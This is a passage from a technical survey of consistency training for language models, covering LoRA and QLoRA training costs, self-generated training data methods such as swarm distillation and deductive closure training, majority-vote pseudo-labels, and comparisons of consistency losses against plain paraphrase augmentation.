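In GPT-3, the matrices that LoRA adapts each have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. With a rank of 4, A and B together have 98,304. Hu and colleagues adapted two such matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers, so they trained about 19 million numbers instead of 175 billion. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. After training, a developer can add BA to W so that the finished model runs as fast as the original.

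With LoRA, Adam has to store running averages only for the small matrices. This cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, and the file that stores the result of training from 350 GB to 35 MB. LoRA saves less computation, because text must still pass forward through all the frozen layers and gradients must pass back. Training speed rose from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU, which shortens training by about a quarter.

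The remaining 350 GB is almost entirely the frozen weights, at 2 bytes each. QLoRA, a method by Dettmers and colleagues, reduces this part too. It stores each frozen weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 values, and chooses those values to suit the bell-shaped distribution that weights usually follow. Small blocks of weights share a scaling factor. The method converts the weights back to 16 bits whenever a calculation needs them, and keeps the trainable matrices at 16 bits. It also moves some of Adam's data into the computer's ordinary memory when the GPU runs short of its own.

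Together these steps cut the memory needed for the 65-billion-weight LLaMA model from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB. Dettmers and colleagues trained a chatbot from it on a single GPU in 24 hours. The table estimates the minimum memory for models of other sizes. The LoRA columns count only the frozen weights, so real runs need somewhat more.

| Weights in the model | Full fine-tuning (16 bytes per weight) | LoRA (2 bytes) | LoRA with 4-bit weights (half a byte) |
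|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million (BERT-base) | 1.8 GB | 0.2 GB | 0.06 GB |
| 7 billion | 112 GB | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 1.1 TB | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 2.8 TB | 350 GB | 88 GB |
| 1 trillion | 16 TB | 2 TB | 500 GB |

Hu and colleagues found that LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language tests. On the largest model they compared there, LoRA averaged 91.3 and full fine-tuning 91.1. Dettmers and colleagues found that LoRA fell short of full fine-tuning on a 7-billion-weight model when they adapted only two matrices per layer, but matched it when they adapted all the main matrices. They did not fully fine-tune the 65-billion-weight model for comparison, so equal quality at that size is an extrapolation. Neither group tested consistency training, though Sadanandan and Behzadan later used LoRA with a consistency loss for their X-ray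 model.

### Costs reported in 2025 and 2026

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 30 billion weights, mostly through Tinker, a commercial service that runs LoRA fine-tuning on its own machines. Tinker let them train on their own consistency objective, so they were not limited to data augmentation.

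One experiment trained three models to ignore a user's wrong suggestion, using 14,222 pairs of prompts. The new method, which samples fresh answers throughout training, cost about $50 for the three models. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers generated beforehand cost about $9 for six runs, including generating the answers. The training service charged about $140 for the final runs of all the experiments. This total excludes earlier attempts and training on a shared computing cluster.

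Testing cost at least as much as training. In the same experiment, generating the answers for evaluation cost about $47. For the other experiments, Han and colleagues used about 112 hours on the cluster's GPUs to test the models, including 45 hours to train a program that attacked them with harmful requests. Safety training needs unusually demanding tests, but any developer who changes a model's weights has to check whether its other abilities have gotten worse.

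These prices don't show what a very large model would cost. The biggest model in the study has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so it is cheap to train for its size.

Africa and Mani fine-tuned models with up to 70 billion weights, also with LoRA. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model took about 20 minutes on two GPUs. Before that, the model generated its own training answers, which took 30 to 90 minutes. The 70-billion-weight models needed four GPUs and about three times as long for each phase, or about 4 GPU-hours for fine-tuning and 6 to 18 for generating the answers.

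The calculation for 10,000 questions gave a little over 2 GPU-hours, and a typical run by Africa and Mani had only about 500 examples. Real training is less efficient than in this calculation, partly because loading a large model takes time and small batches leave a GPU partly idle. Even so, the totals are in the same range, and training takes hours on a few GPUs rather than weeks on hundreds.

Africa and Mani trained their smaller models five times with different random seeds, but the 70-billion-weight models only once because of the computing required, even though they had access to a national supercomputer. At that size they used only methods that fine-tune a model on its own answers. They tested losses that directly compare two prompts only on models of up to 20 billion weights. Their experiments therefore show that consistency training by ordinary fine-tuning is practical at 70 billion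 weights, but not how much computing a paired loss would need at that size.

Developers have also trained their own commercial models this way. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied it to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They updated only the weights in the model's attention layers to save memory, which suggests that memory is a constraint even for a company with its own data centres. The training sets were small. To train resistance to harmful requests, they used 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model, and one pass over the data. They tried several learning rates for each method, so the search for good settings probably took more computation than the final run.

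### Who still faces the cost

The 2022 claim about the cost of retraining no longer holds for models of up to about 70 billion weights, provided the weights are accessible. QLoRA can fine-tune a 65-billion-weight model on a single 48 GB GPU, and people without a GPU can pay a service to do the training. A university group can now afford experiments that would have needed a large cluster with full fine-tuning.

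Full fine-tuning of the largest models is still impractical for many researchers. It would take about 16 TB of memory for a model with a trillion weights. Even storing the weights at 4 bits each would take 500 GB, which is more than a typical workstation has. Retraining is also difficult, though less so, for researchers who need to repeat an experiment many times to tell a real effect from chance. Many of the gains from consistency losses are only a few percentage points, so a single run on a very large model may not show whether a gain is real.

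People who can use a model only through its developer's interface cannot change its weights directly, however much computing power they have. If the developer offers fine-tuning on example answers, they can add paraphrases or implied questions to the examples. Otherwise they have to correct answers after the model produces them. ConCoRD suits this case in principle because it works without access to the weights, but it needs a probability for each candidate answer, which not every interface provides. Sampling several answers and counting how often each appears would give a rough substitute, but would require even more queries.

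## Models that write their own consistency training data, from 2022

LoRA reduced the computation needed for consistency training, but someone still had to supply the data. Elazar and colleagues had to correct and check 328 patterns, and Ray and colleagues trained a separate network to generate questions. A generative model can do much of this work itself. It can answer an unlabelled question under several prompts, judge its own answers, and write new statements that follow from old ones. Pres and colleagues argue that proposing a related question, or judging whether two answers agree, is much easier for a model than producing consistent answers from scratch.

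From 2022, researchers used models' own output as pseudo-labels. This first removed the need for correct answers, though most of these methods still used prompts written by people. Without correct answers to check against, the methods rely on the model itself to resolve conflicts, favouring the answer to which it assigns a higher probability or that it gives more often.

### Training one prompt on another's prediction

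Zhou and colleagues used T0, a model already trained to follow written prompts for many tasks, in versions with 3 and 11 billion weights. They took 11 datasets that T0 had not seen, covering tasks such as natural language inference and choosing the right ending for a story, and ignored the labels. A public collection supplied 4 to 15 prompts for each dataset, all asking for the same thing in different words. Their method, swarm distillation, handles each unlabelled example in three steps:

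1. It puts the example into every prompt and records the model's probabilities for the possible answers.
2. It shuffles these predictions among the prompts.
3. It trains the model to give, under each prompt, the prediction that the shuffle assigned to it.

If qᵢ is the prediction under prompt i and pⱼ the model's distribution under prompt j, the loss for the pair is

−Σ qᵢ(y) log pⱼ(y)

Training treats qᵢ as a fixed target, so only pⱼ changes. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues later proved in *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) that over many pairs this pulls each prompt's prediction towards the average of all the predictions.

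Zhou and colleagues guarded against collapse without the second loss that Elazar and colleagues had needed to keep BERT's knowledge intact. They used LoRA with a rank of 1, which trains only about 1.7 million parameters in the smaller T0. They also saved copies of the model during training and chose among them using Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Kappa always fell steadily once a model began to collapse, so they kept the copy from just before the fall. Without either safeguard, accuracy on the story endings dropped from 86.5% to 51.5%, about what guessing between two endings would give. With both, it was 87.3%.

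The table shows five of the datasets. Accuracy is measured on the predictions averaged across prompts. In the control, the model is trained on each prompt with its own predictions for that same prompt, so nothing pushes its predictions for different prompts to agree.

| Dataset | T0 (3 billion weights) | Control | Swarm distillation | Kappa before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 64.6% | 64.9% | 75.2% | 0.644 / 0.662 |
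| COPA (causes and effects) | 78.0% | 82.3% | 82.7% | 0.586 / 0.699 |
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 27.8% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 0.164 / 0.402 |
| ANLI R1 (harder inference) | 34.6% | 36.1% | 38.4% | 0.221 / 0.145 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 69.2% | 69.2% | 58.3% | 0.255 / 0.462 |

Accuracy rose on 9 of the 11 datasets. The researchers varied the number of unlabelled examples on two datasets, and on both, ten examples were enough for much of the gain. But on COPA and HellaSwag, most of the improvement also appeared in the control. The large gain on RTE did depend on comparing prompts, but the researchers had also used RTE's labelled validation questions to choose their training settings. On WSC the model became far more consistent but much less accurate. Another checkpoint from the same training run would have beaten the original T0, but selecting by kappa did not identify it.

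The method also transferred poorly to a newer model. When Hejabi and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-3B, agreement between prompts fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points over the same 11 datasets, although F1 rose by 1.4.

### Training on answers that pass the model's own check

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7+8, but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) measured how often models agree with their own answers when later asked to judge them. GPT-4 was consistent in 76% of cases, on tasks where random verdicts would score about 50%.

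Their training method uses one model in both roles. For trivia questions it works like this:

1. The model writes a correct answer and a misleading one, such as "Walter" and "John" for Bruce Willis's real first name.
2. In a separate prompt, the model sees the two answers in random order and picks the correct one.
3. The method keeps the example only if the model picks the answer that it had offered as correct.
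4. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of both the answers and the verdict.

The new model then generates data for another round, and fine-tuning starts again from the original model. Without the random order, a model that always chose option A would look consistent. As in Ray and colleagues' module, training never penalises a contradiction. The method discards contradictory examples, so it is a filter on self-generated data rather than a consistency loss.

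Li, Shrivastava and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B with LoRA on six tasks, including arithmetic, trivia, rewriting text in a given style and answering harmful questions safely. The last two columns are simple averages of the scores on the six tasks.

| Alpaca-30B | Consistency | Quality of answers | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.1% | 64% | 80% |
| Trained on all its output, unfiltered | 63.4% | 64% | 81% |
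| Filtered, round 1 | 85.9% | 76% | 87% |
| Filtered, round 2 | 93.0% | 77% | 88% |
| Filtered, round 3 | 94.1% | 74% | 88% |

The improvement came from the filter, since training on all the data without it changed little. But the third round made the model slightly more consistent and its answers worse. Most of that decline came from a task in which the model must change one number in an equation to reach a new total. Its score on that task fell from 62.5% to 47.5%, while its consistency stayed at 97%.

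On trivia questions, consistency rose from 79.9% to 96.4%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%, less than the 68.4% from unfiltered training. If both final figures cover the same questions, the model gave a wrong answer and then endorsed it on at least 29% of them, though the strict scoring may have marked some correct answers wrong because they were worded unexpectedly. Filtering would have raised the accuracy of the training answers by only about two points, because consistent examples were about ten points more accurate than inconsistent ones and four fifths of the examples were already consistent.

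Alpaca-7B, a weaker model, gained less. Its consistency on rewriting text rose from 61% to 82%, but the quality of its rewrites fell from 61% to 60%. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that its initial answers and verdicts were too poor for agreement between them to mean much.

### Deductive closure training

The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, had a model write part of that closure and then trained it on the result. Their method starts from a seed statement, which can come from a trusted source or from the model:

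1. The model writes statements that the seed implies and others that contradict it.
2. For each statement, including the seed, the model estimates the probability that it is true.
3. The method finds the most probable set of true/false labels that respects the implications and contradictions.
4. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on the statements labelled true.

The third step resembles ConCoRD, but its result becomes training data, so the model doesn't need a solver when it later answers questions. The probability of a set of labels is the product of the individual labels' probabilities. If the seed is true, every implication must be true and every contradiction false, but if it is false, the other statements can take any labels.

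Take a false seed that Akyürek and colleagues use, "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", with four generated statements and invented probabilities:

| Statement | Relation to the seed | Probability of being true | Label if the seed is true | Best label if the seed is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country music originated in the United Kingdom | Seed | 0.6 | True | False |
| Country music originated in Europe | Implied | 0.3 | True | False |
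| Britain had country music before America did | Implied | 0.4 | True | False |
| Country music originated in the United States | Contradicts | 0.9 | False | True |
| Country music originated in the American South | Contradicts | 0.8 | False | True |

Keeping the seed leaves only one permitted set of labels, with a probability of

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00144

Rejecting the seed allows each of the others its more probable label:

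0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.121

The second set is 84 times as probable, so the method rejects the seed, even though the model on its own rated the seed more likely true than false. The training set consists of the two statements about America. For a fact-checking task, it can also include the three rejected statements, each written as a request to verify the statement, with "false" as the answer.

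Under this rule, an implication with a low probability counts against the seed, but even a certain implication does not count in the seed's favour, because it could also be true if the seed were false. The method can therefore reject a seed that the model gave a probability above 0.5, but it cannot accept a true seed that the model gave a probability below 0.5. It also fails when the model's errors are consistent with each other. If the model had given both implications a probability of 0.6 and both contradictions 0.4, the method would have kept the seed and all five labels would have been wrong.

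### What deductive closure training achieved

All the experiments used Llama-2-7B with LoRA. In the version without outside data, the model wrote 93 claims and expanded them to 586 statements. Its accuracy at judging claims from CREAK, a fact-checking dataset, rose from 71.7% to 83.5%. Training on the 93 claims alone reached 80.0%, and training on the expanded set without the third step reached 77.5%. Results varied by several points between runs, so the advantage over training on the 93 claims alone is uncertain.

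One test used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. Before training, the model accepted both claims in 34.4% of the pairs. The full method cut this to 19.2%, but training on the seeds alone cut it to 20.4%, so most of the gain in consistency came from training the model on its own judgements of single claims, not from the implications between them.

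Akyürek and colleagues checked 100 of the generated implications and contradictions by hand and found only 74 valid. When asked to recheck them, the model kept 33, of which 27 were valid. In another experiment, the model generated facts related to the test claims, and training on those facts gave 84.5% accuracy. Adding unchecked implications lowered this to 80.3%, while adding rechecked ones raised it to 85.5%. Using the same kind of reasoning to correct the answers, without training, gave 77.7%.

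The method is more convincing when the seed comes from a trusted source, because the model then only has to infer what follows from it. After ordinary fine-tuning on facts such as "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence", the model could name the child of a given parent only 2.2% of the time. With generated implications in the training data, this rose to 48.3%, although accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. On questions that combine ten newly taught facts with older knowledge, accuracy rose from 0.7% to 41.7%, but only 36% of the statements generated for this test strictly followed from the new fact. For example, the model inferred that the basketball player Chauncey Billups was born in Finland from a statement associating him with pesäpallo, a sport popular there.

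### Training towards the majority answer

Hejabi and colleagues returned to Zhou and colleagues' datasets and prompts with a different target. Suppose that three prompts give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.57, so swarm distillation would pull all three towards a weak "yes", although two of the three prompts answered "no". Flip-flop consistency sides with the two:

1. It records the model's top answer under every prompt.
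2. If more than half of the prompts agree, their answer becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise it skips the example.
3. It trains the model to give the pseudo-label under every prompt, using the ordinary loss.
4. It adds a consistency loss that pulls the remaining prompts towards the average distribution of the most confident prompts in the majority, and pulls those confident prompts towards each other.

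With Qwen2.5-3B and LoRA, agreement between prompts rose by an average of 11.6 percentage points and F1 by 8.9. Without the fourth step, the gains were 11.7 and 8.4, so nearly all of the improvement came from the majority labels rather than the consistency loss. Llama-3.2-3B improved by similar amounts. F1 also rose on datasets not used for training, in 74 of 80 combinations of training and test data, though the researchers left out the three training datasets that had given poor results.

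They also measured how good the majority labels were before training, which makes it possible to compare the labels with the outcome.

| Dataset (Qwen2.5-3B) | F1 of majority labels | Model's F1 before / after | Agreement before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze | 89.2 | 85.4 / 96.3 | 85.2% / 97.3% |
| RTE | 83.1 | 77.9 / 81.6 | 85.1% / 93.4% |
| HellaSwag | 37.8 | 35.4 / 70.3 | 50.9% / 77.0% |
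| WSC | 38.7 | 42.4 / 41.7 | 74.3% / 75.2% |
| CB | 35.8 | 31.7 / 31.8 | 46.7% / 50.3% |
| WiC | 1.2 | 11.5 / 10.0 | 85.0% / 87.0% |

WiC tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A model that almost always answers "no" gets an F1 near zero for "yes" even if half of its answers are right, so the score of 1.2 probably doesn't mean that nearly all the labels were wrong. But such a model can learn little from its own majority answers. In the last three rows, training made the model more consistent without improving its score. Llama lost more on WiC, where its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8 while agreement rose from 59% to 65%.

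These drops may understate the danger, because Hejabi and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose which checkpoint to keep, although the training itself needs no labels. Zhou and colleagues chose a checkpoint without labels, and their model lost 11 points on WSC.

### How often the common answer is wrong

Akyürek and colleagues give a condition under which a simplified version of deductive closure training will not lower the chance of a right answer to a related question. If 80% of the model's seed answers are correct, it is enough that seeing a correct seed multiplies that chance by at least 1/0.8, or 1.25. For example, if a correct seed raised the chance from 60% to 75%, the overall chance would still be 0.8 × 75% = 60% even if incorrect seeds never led to a right answer. If only half of the seeds were correct, a correct one would have to double the chance to meet the condition,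 which is impossible when the chance starts at 60%.

Majority voting has a similar threshold. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, for questions with two possible answers, the most common answer tends to be right when each sample is more likely right than wrong, and tends to be wrong when each is more likely wrong. If single samples are right 60% of the time, voting over 15 independent samples raises label accuracy to about 79%, but if they are right 40% of the time, it lowers accuracy to about 21%.

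The threshold matters most on hard questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. *RESTRAIN* (2025) found that the majority's chance of being right fell almost linearly as its share of the votes shrank, which supports skipping examples without a clear majority.

An answer can be wrong even when a large majority of a model's samples agree on it. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 random samples and in its default response. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion weights. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many of these stable errors, or slightly more. Agreement between samples separated right answers from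 varying errors well, but did no better than chance on stable ones. A second model may help, because the errors are often specific to one model. When Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

Training on a wrong consensus can also make agreement a less informative sign of correctness. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) redrew the same data as charts in different styles and asked vision-language models questions about them. One wrong answer tended to dominate the others, and agreement typically had to exceed about 67–75% to guarantee a right answer. If wrong answers had been split evenly between two alternatives, any answer with more than half of the votes would have been right. Fine-tuning a model on its own consensus lowered accuracy in all five runs, though by varying amounts. They argue that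 training for agreement gathers scattered errors into a single wrong answer, which then looks like a reliable consensus.

Wrong labels do not always do this much damage. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that training with a model's own consensus raised the accuracy of its majority answers by 2.4 to 3.3 points on four hard benchmarks, and that more majorities changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, 2026), which studies agreement as a reward, offers a reason. The model uses the same weights for every question, so a wrong label on one question has little effect unless the errors on many questions push the weights in the same direction. Across five models, Wilson found that the errors did this no more than random rewards would.

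On HellaSwag, the correct ending can be in any of four positions, so wrong labels may largely cancel out. This could explain why flip-flop training nearly doubled the F1 score there despite poor majority labels. On WiC, if the model leans towards "no" on almost every question, nearly all its wrong labels will be "no", and they won't cancel out.

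## Consistency losses against plain data augmentation, from 2024

Majority votes and implications that the model writes itself make it possible to train on questions nobody has answered. Developers who fine-tune a chat model often have the answers, so they can train it on several wordings of each question with the ordinary loss. A consistency loss is worth adding only if it works better than this data augmentation. It also has less inconsistency to correct than it had in Elazar and colleagues' BERT, because greater size and ordinary training have already made many models more consistent.

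### How much inconsistency ordinary training leaves

Larger models have generally been more consistent, but the size of the gain has varied. On ParaRel in 2023, Hagström and colleagues found a difference of only four points between LLaMA models with 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, found a larger effect on multiple-choice questions, each worded in three ways. Choi measured a model's accuracy under each wording and took the standard deviation of the three figures. On general-knowledge questions, the standard deviation averaged about 0.22 for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, 0.11 for the 70-billion version and 0.10 for the 405-billion version. However, Choi had kept only questions on which the 8-billion version was inconsistent, which put it at a disadvantage. On mathematics questions, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights was more consistent than one with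 30 billion.

Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a chat or reasoning model, can matter more than size. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prepared three paraphrases of each of 100 competition mathematics problems and sampled 16 answers to every paraphrase. They counted a paraphrase as solved if at least one of the 16 answers was right. Fragility is the share of problems that the model failed under at least one paraphrase, out of those it solved under at least one.

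| Model | Solved under all three paraphrases | Solved under at least one | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, pretrained only | 33% | 55% | 40% |
| Fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions | 65% | 81% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B as released | 87% | 90% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, pretrained only | 5% | 22% | 77% |
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | 21% | 46% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B as released, with reinforcement learning | 20% | 45% | 56% |

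Li, Zhu and colleagues trained the models in the second and fifth rows themselves, using the ordinary loss. Qwen's developers had the model write its own solutions while a larger model supplied target probabilities for each token. Neither method includes a consistency loss, yet fragility fell from 40% to 20% and then to 3%.

Much of this fall could come from greater accuracy alone. If wording made no difference and a model had a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try, it would solve a given paraphrase within 16 tries 56% of the time, and its fragility would be 81%. With a 20% chance per try, its fragility would be 8%. The 3% for Qwen3-8B therefore means that the model can nearly always find a solution under every wording, not that its individual answers agree 97% of the time. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, left its model about as fragile as the fine-tuned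 version.

### Inconsistency that comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the prompt sensitivity researchers measure comes from the scoring method. A strict scorer can mark a correct answer wrong only because a new prompt led the model to phrase it differently.

The measured gap between prompts can depend heavily on how answers are scored. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) scored the same models in two ways. Rouge-L compares the model's written answer with the correct one by the longest sequence of words they share. Rank classification provides a list of possible answers and checks whether the model gives the correct one the highest probability. For a version of Qwen3-8B trained on many phrasings, the average gap between the best and worst prompt was 28 points under Rouge-L but only 7 under rank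 classification.

The smaller figure may not be the right one. Rank classification misses failures that a user would notice, such as ignoring the requested format. Rouge-L, however, gives partial credit to a wrong answer that shares words with the right one. Sadrieh used Rouge-L as the main measure because people use these models to write answers, not to rank them.

### Three kinds of training

The simplest method varies the phrasing of the prompt and keeps the ordinary loss. *PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025), short for prompt-agnostic fine-tuning, takes this approach. A commercial language model writes paraphrases of the prompt, and training switches to the next paraphrase every few steps.

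Choi's method also keeps the ordinary loss, but it trains the model to restate the question, write a paraphrase, confirm that the same option is still correct, and then answer. On general-knowledge questions, this lowered the standard deviation for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.22 to 0.16 and raised accuracy from 78.1% to 79.8%. In mathematics, it made the same model more consistent but cut its accuracy from 73.8% to 68.5%, while Mistral-7B became more accurate and slightly less consistent. During testing, Choi prompted only the fine-tuned models to write the paraphrase first, so some of the improvement may come from the prompt rather than the training.

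A divergence penalty compares the model's output distributions under two phrasings, as Elazar and colleagues' loss did. Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) introduced a version for generative models, called PPCL, in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

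If one wording gives NBC a probability of 0.8 and ABC 0.2, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.6, then M is 0.6 and 0.4, and the divergence is about 0.086. The divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, so a single pair of very different predictions cannot dominate the loss.

PPCL handles answers of several words by feeding the model the correct answer one token at a time, recording its prediction for each next token, and averaging these predictions. This avoids comparing two freely written answers, but it requires the correct answer and measures agreement only while the model is being fed that answer. A model can therefore score well and still write different answers when it generates them freely.

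A contrastive loss works on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced one called CoIN in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*. Each training group contains an example in two phrasings, whose hidden states are h and h⁺, and a different example in two phrasings, whose hidden states are both written h⁻. The loss is

−log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h, h⁻)/τ) ) ]

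In this formula, sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss falls as the two phrasings of one example move closer together and the other example moves away. It also discourages one form of collapse, because a model that gave every input the same hidden state would have a loss of log 3, or about 1.10, while the minimum is zero.

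### A controlled comparison

Sadrieh trained models with all three methods on the same examples. The training data covered 48 datasets for tasks such as summarising texts, answering questions and judging sentiment, with about five human-written phrasings per dataset on average. The models were tested with new phrasings on 11 datasets for other kinds of task, including RTE, HellaSwag and WiC, which Zhou and colleagues had also used. Sadrieh fully fine-tuned the two smaller models and used LoRA for the two with 8 billion weights.

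Sadrieh's main measure of inconsistency is local variance, the variance of a model's scores on a single example across all the phrasings. If each answer is scored 0 or 1, local variance is 0 when every phrasing gets the same score and 0.25 when half of them succeed. The average across examples leaves out those on which no phrasing scored at least 0.375, because otherwise a model that failed on every phrasing would look consistent.

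Comparing the average scores of whole prompts would miss much of this variation. Suppose one prompt works only on half of the examples and another only on the other half. Both average 50%, yet they give different results on every example. In Sadrieh's tests, averaging each prompt's scores before comparing them removed 54% of the typical gap between the best and worst phrasing of an example. Choosing a better prompt for the whole dataset therefore cannot remove most of the inconsistency.

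Four methods in the table use only the ordinary loss. One of them trains on a single phrasing of each example, and the other three train on several phrasings but arrange them differently. "Shuffled" mixes all examples and phrasings at random. "One at a time" follows PAFT's schedule, which uses a single phrasing in each batch. "All in one batch" puts every phrasing of an example into the same batch, which PPCL also requires. Each cell gives the average Rouge-L score out of 100, then the local variance.

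| Training | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phrasing (average of three runs) | 48.2 / 0.128 | 51.7 / 0.136 | 63.4 / 0.036 | 53.6 / 0.032 |
| Several, shuffled | 52.2 / 0.114 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 59.9 / 0.033 |
| Several, one at a time (PAFT) | 54.0 / 0.115 | 53.9 / 0.124 | 64.9 / 0.029 | 58.0 / 0.033 |
| Several, all in one batch | 50.4 / 0.119 | 54.7 / 0.111 | 64.0 / 0.034 | 56.1 / 0.034 |
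| PPCL | 52.1 / 0.124 | 51.1 / 0.143 | 65.5 / 0.022 | 56.9 / 0.036 |
| CoIN | 51.0 / 0.119 | 54.5 / 0.130 | 64.3 / 0.035 | 59.4 / 0.030 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 / 0.067 | 54.1 / 0.056 | 64.3 / 0.026 | 55.0 / 0.034 |
| Prompt-DARE | 48.1 / 0.063 | 54.0 / 0.056 | 63.7 / 0.029 | 54.6 / 0.033 |

Shuffled phrasings gave the best scores on three of the four models, and PAFT's schedule was best on the fourth. Shuffling raised scores by 2 to 6 points over a single phrasing. Part of this gain may come from longer training, since models were trained on several phrasings for about five times as many steps.

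Comparing PPCL with "all in one batch", which uses the same batches without the divergence penalty, shows the penalty's effect most clearly. With the penalty, local variance fell by a third on Llama3.1-8B but rose on the other three models. Scores rose by 1 to 2 points on three models and fell by nearly 4 on Qwen3-0.6B. Sadrieh chose the strength of the penalty on Llama3.2-1B alone, so it may not have suited the other models. The two methods also used different learning rates, except on Qwen3-8B, where the penalty made little difference to either measure.

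### Why the gains did not carry over

Sadrieh also tested the models on new examples of the training tasks, in the phrasings used for training. PPCL is designed to reduce divergence between phrasings, and in this test it had the lowest divergence of any method on both Llama models. It did not keep that advantage on the new tasks. For Llama3.1-8B, the penalty cut the divergence from 0.025 to 0.021 on the training tasks, but on the new tasks the divergence was 0.062 with the penalty and 0.058 without it.

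This makes PPCL's one success hard to explain. With PPCL, Llama3.1-8B's answers to new tasks varied less, although its output distributions were no closer together. The learning rate could be responsible, since it was twice that of the runs without a penalty.

The gains from plain augmentation also carry over poorly to new tasks. For Llama3.2-1B, training on several shuffled phrasings instead of one cut local variance by 62% on the training tasks but by only 11% on new ones. Elazar and colleagues' loss did carry over to new relations, but Sadrieh's models had to handle new kinds of task. They were trained on summaries and sentiment, then tested on problems such as natural language inference.

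CoIN failed in a different way. Its loss uses the hidden state after the last word of the correct answer, and the two examples in a group always have different answers. The model can therefore reduce the loss by encoding the answer in that hidden state, without learning that two questions mean the same thing. Sadrieh's measurements fit this explanation. CoIN's hidden states grouped phrasings by example very clearly at the end of the answer, but at the end of the question, CoIN-trained Llama models grouped them less well than Llama models trained on shuffled phrasings.

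Sadrieh then moved the loss to the end of the question on the two small models. The hidden states there now clustered clearly by example across phrasings, but the answers did not become more consistent. The average score hardly changed on Llama3.2-1B and dropped by 4.4 points on Qwen3-0.6B. Across the other methods, better clustering at the end of the question had correlated with higher scores, so the experiment shows that this correlation was a poor guide to what training should target.

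### Phrasings that pull in different directions

Sadrieh's own methods, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, change how training combines the phrasings, rather than adding a loss. Each phrasing of an example produces its own gradient, and ordinary training averages these gradients. In Llama3.2-1B, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite signs on 57% of the parameters, and averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth. The conflict was greatest in the early layers.

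The 57% is less serious than it sounds, because if the gradients for the five phrasings pointed in random directions, at least two would disagree on about 94% of the parameters. The gradients also had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, so they pointed in the same general direction and differed in the details.

Prompt-TIES removes these differences in three steps:

1. It sets the smallest 20% of the values in each phrasing's gradient to zero.
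2. For each parameter, it adds up the remaining values and takes the sign of the total.
3. It averages only the values that have this sign.

Suppose three phrasings give a parameter gradients of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. Ordinary averaging gives 0.23. Prompt-TIES drops the −0.2 and averages the other two to get 0.45. Prompt-DARE has a different first step, which removes 20% of the values at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Both methods must store a separate gradient for every phrasing, so five phrasings need five times the usual gradient memory, though the gradients can be split across several GPUs.

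On the two fully fine-tuned models, Prompt-TIES cut local variance by 44% and 50% compared with ordinary averaging over the same batches, and lowered scores by about half a point. It helped less on Llama3.1-8B and not at all on Qwen3-8B. Sadrieh suspects LoRA is the reason, because its small matrices may not represent different updates in comparable coordinates.

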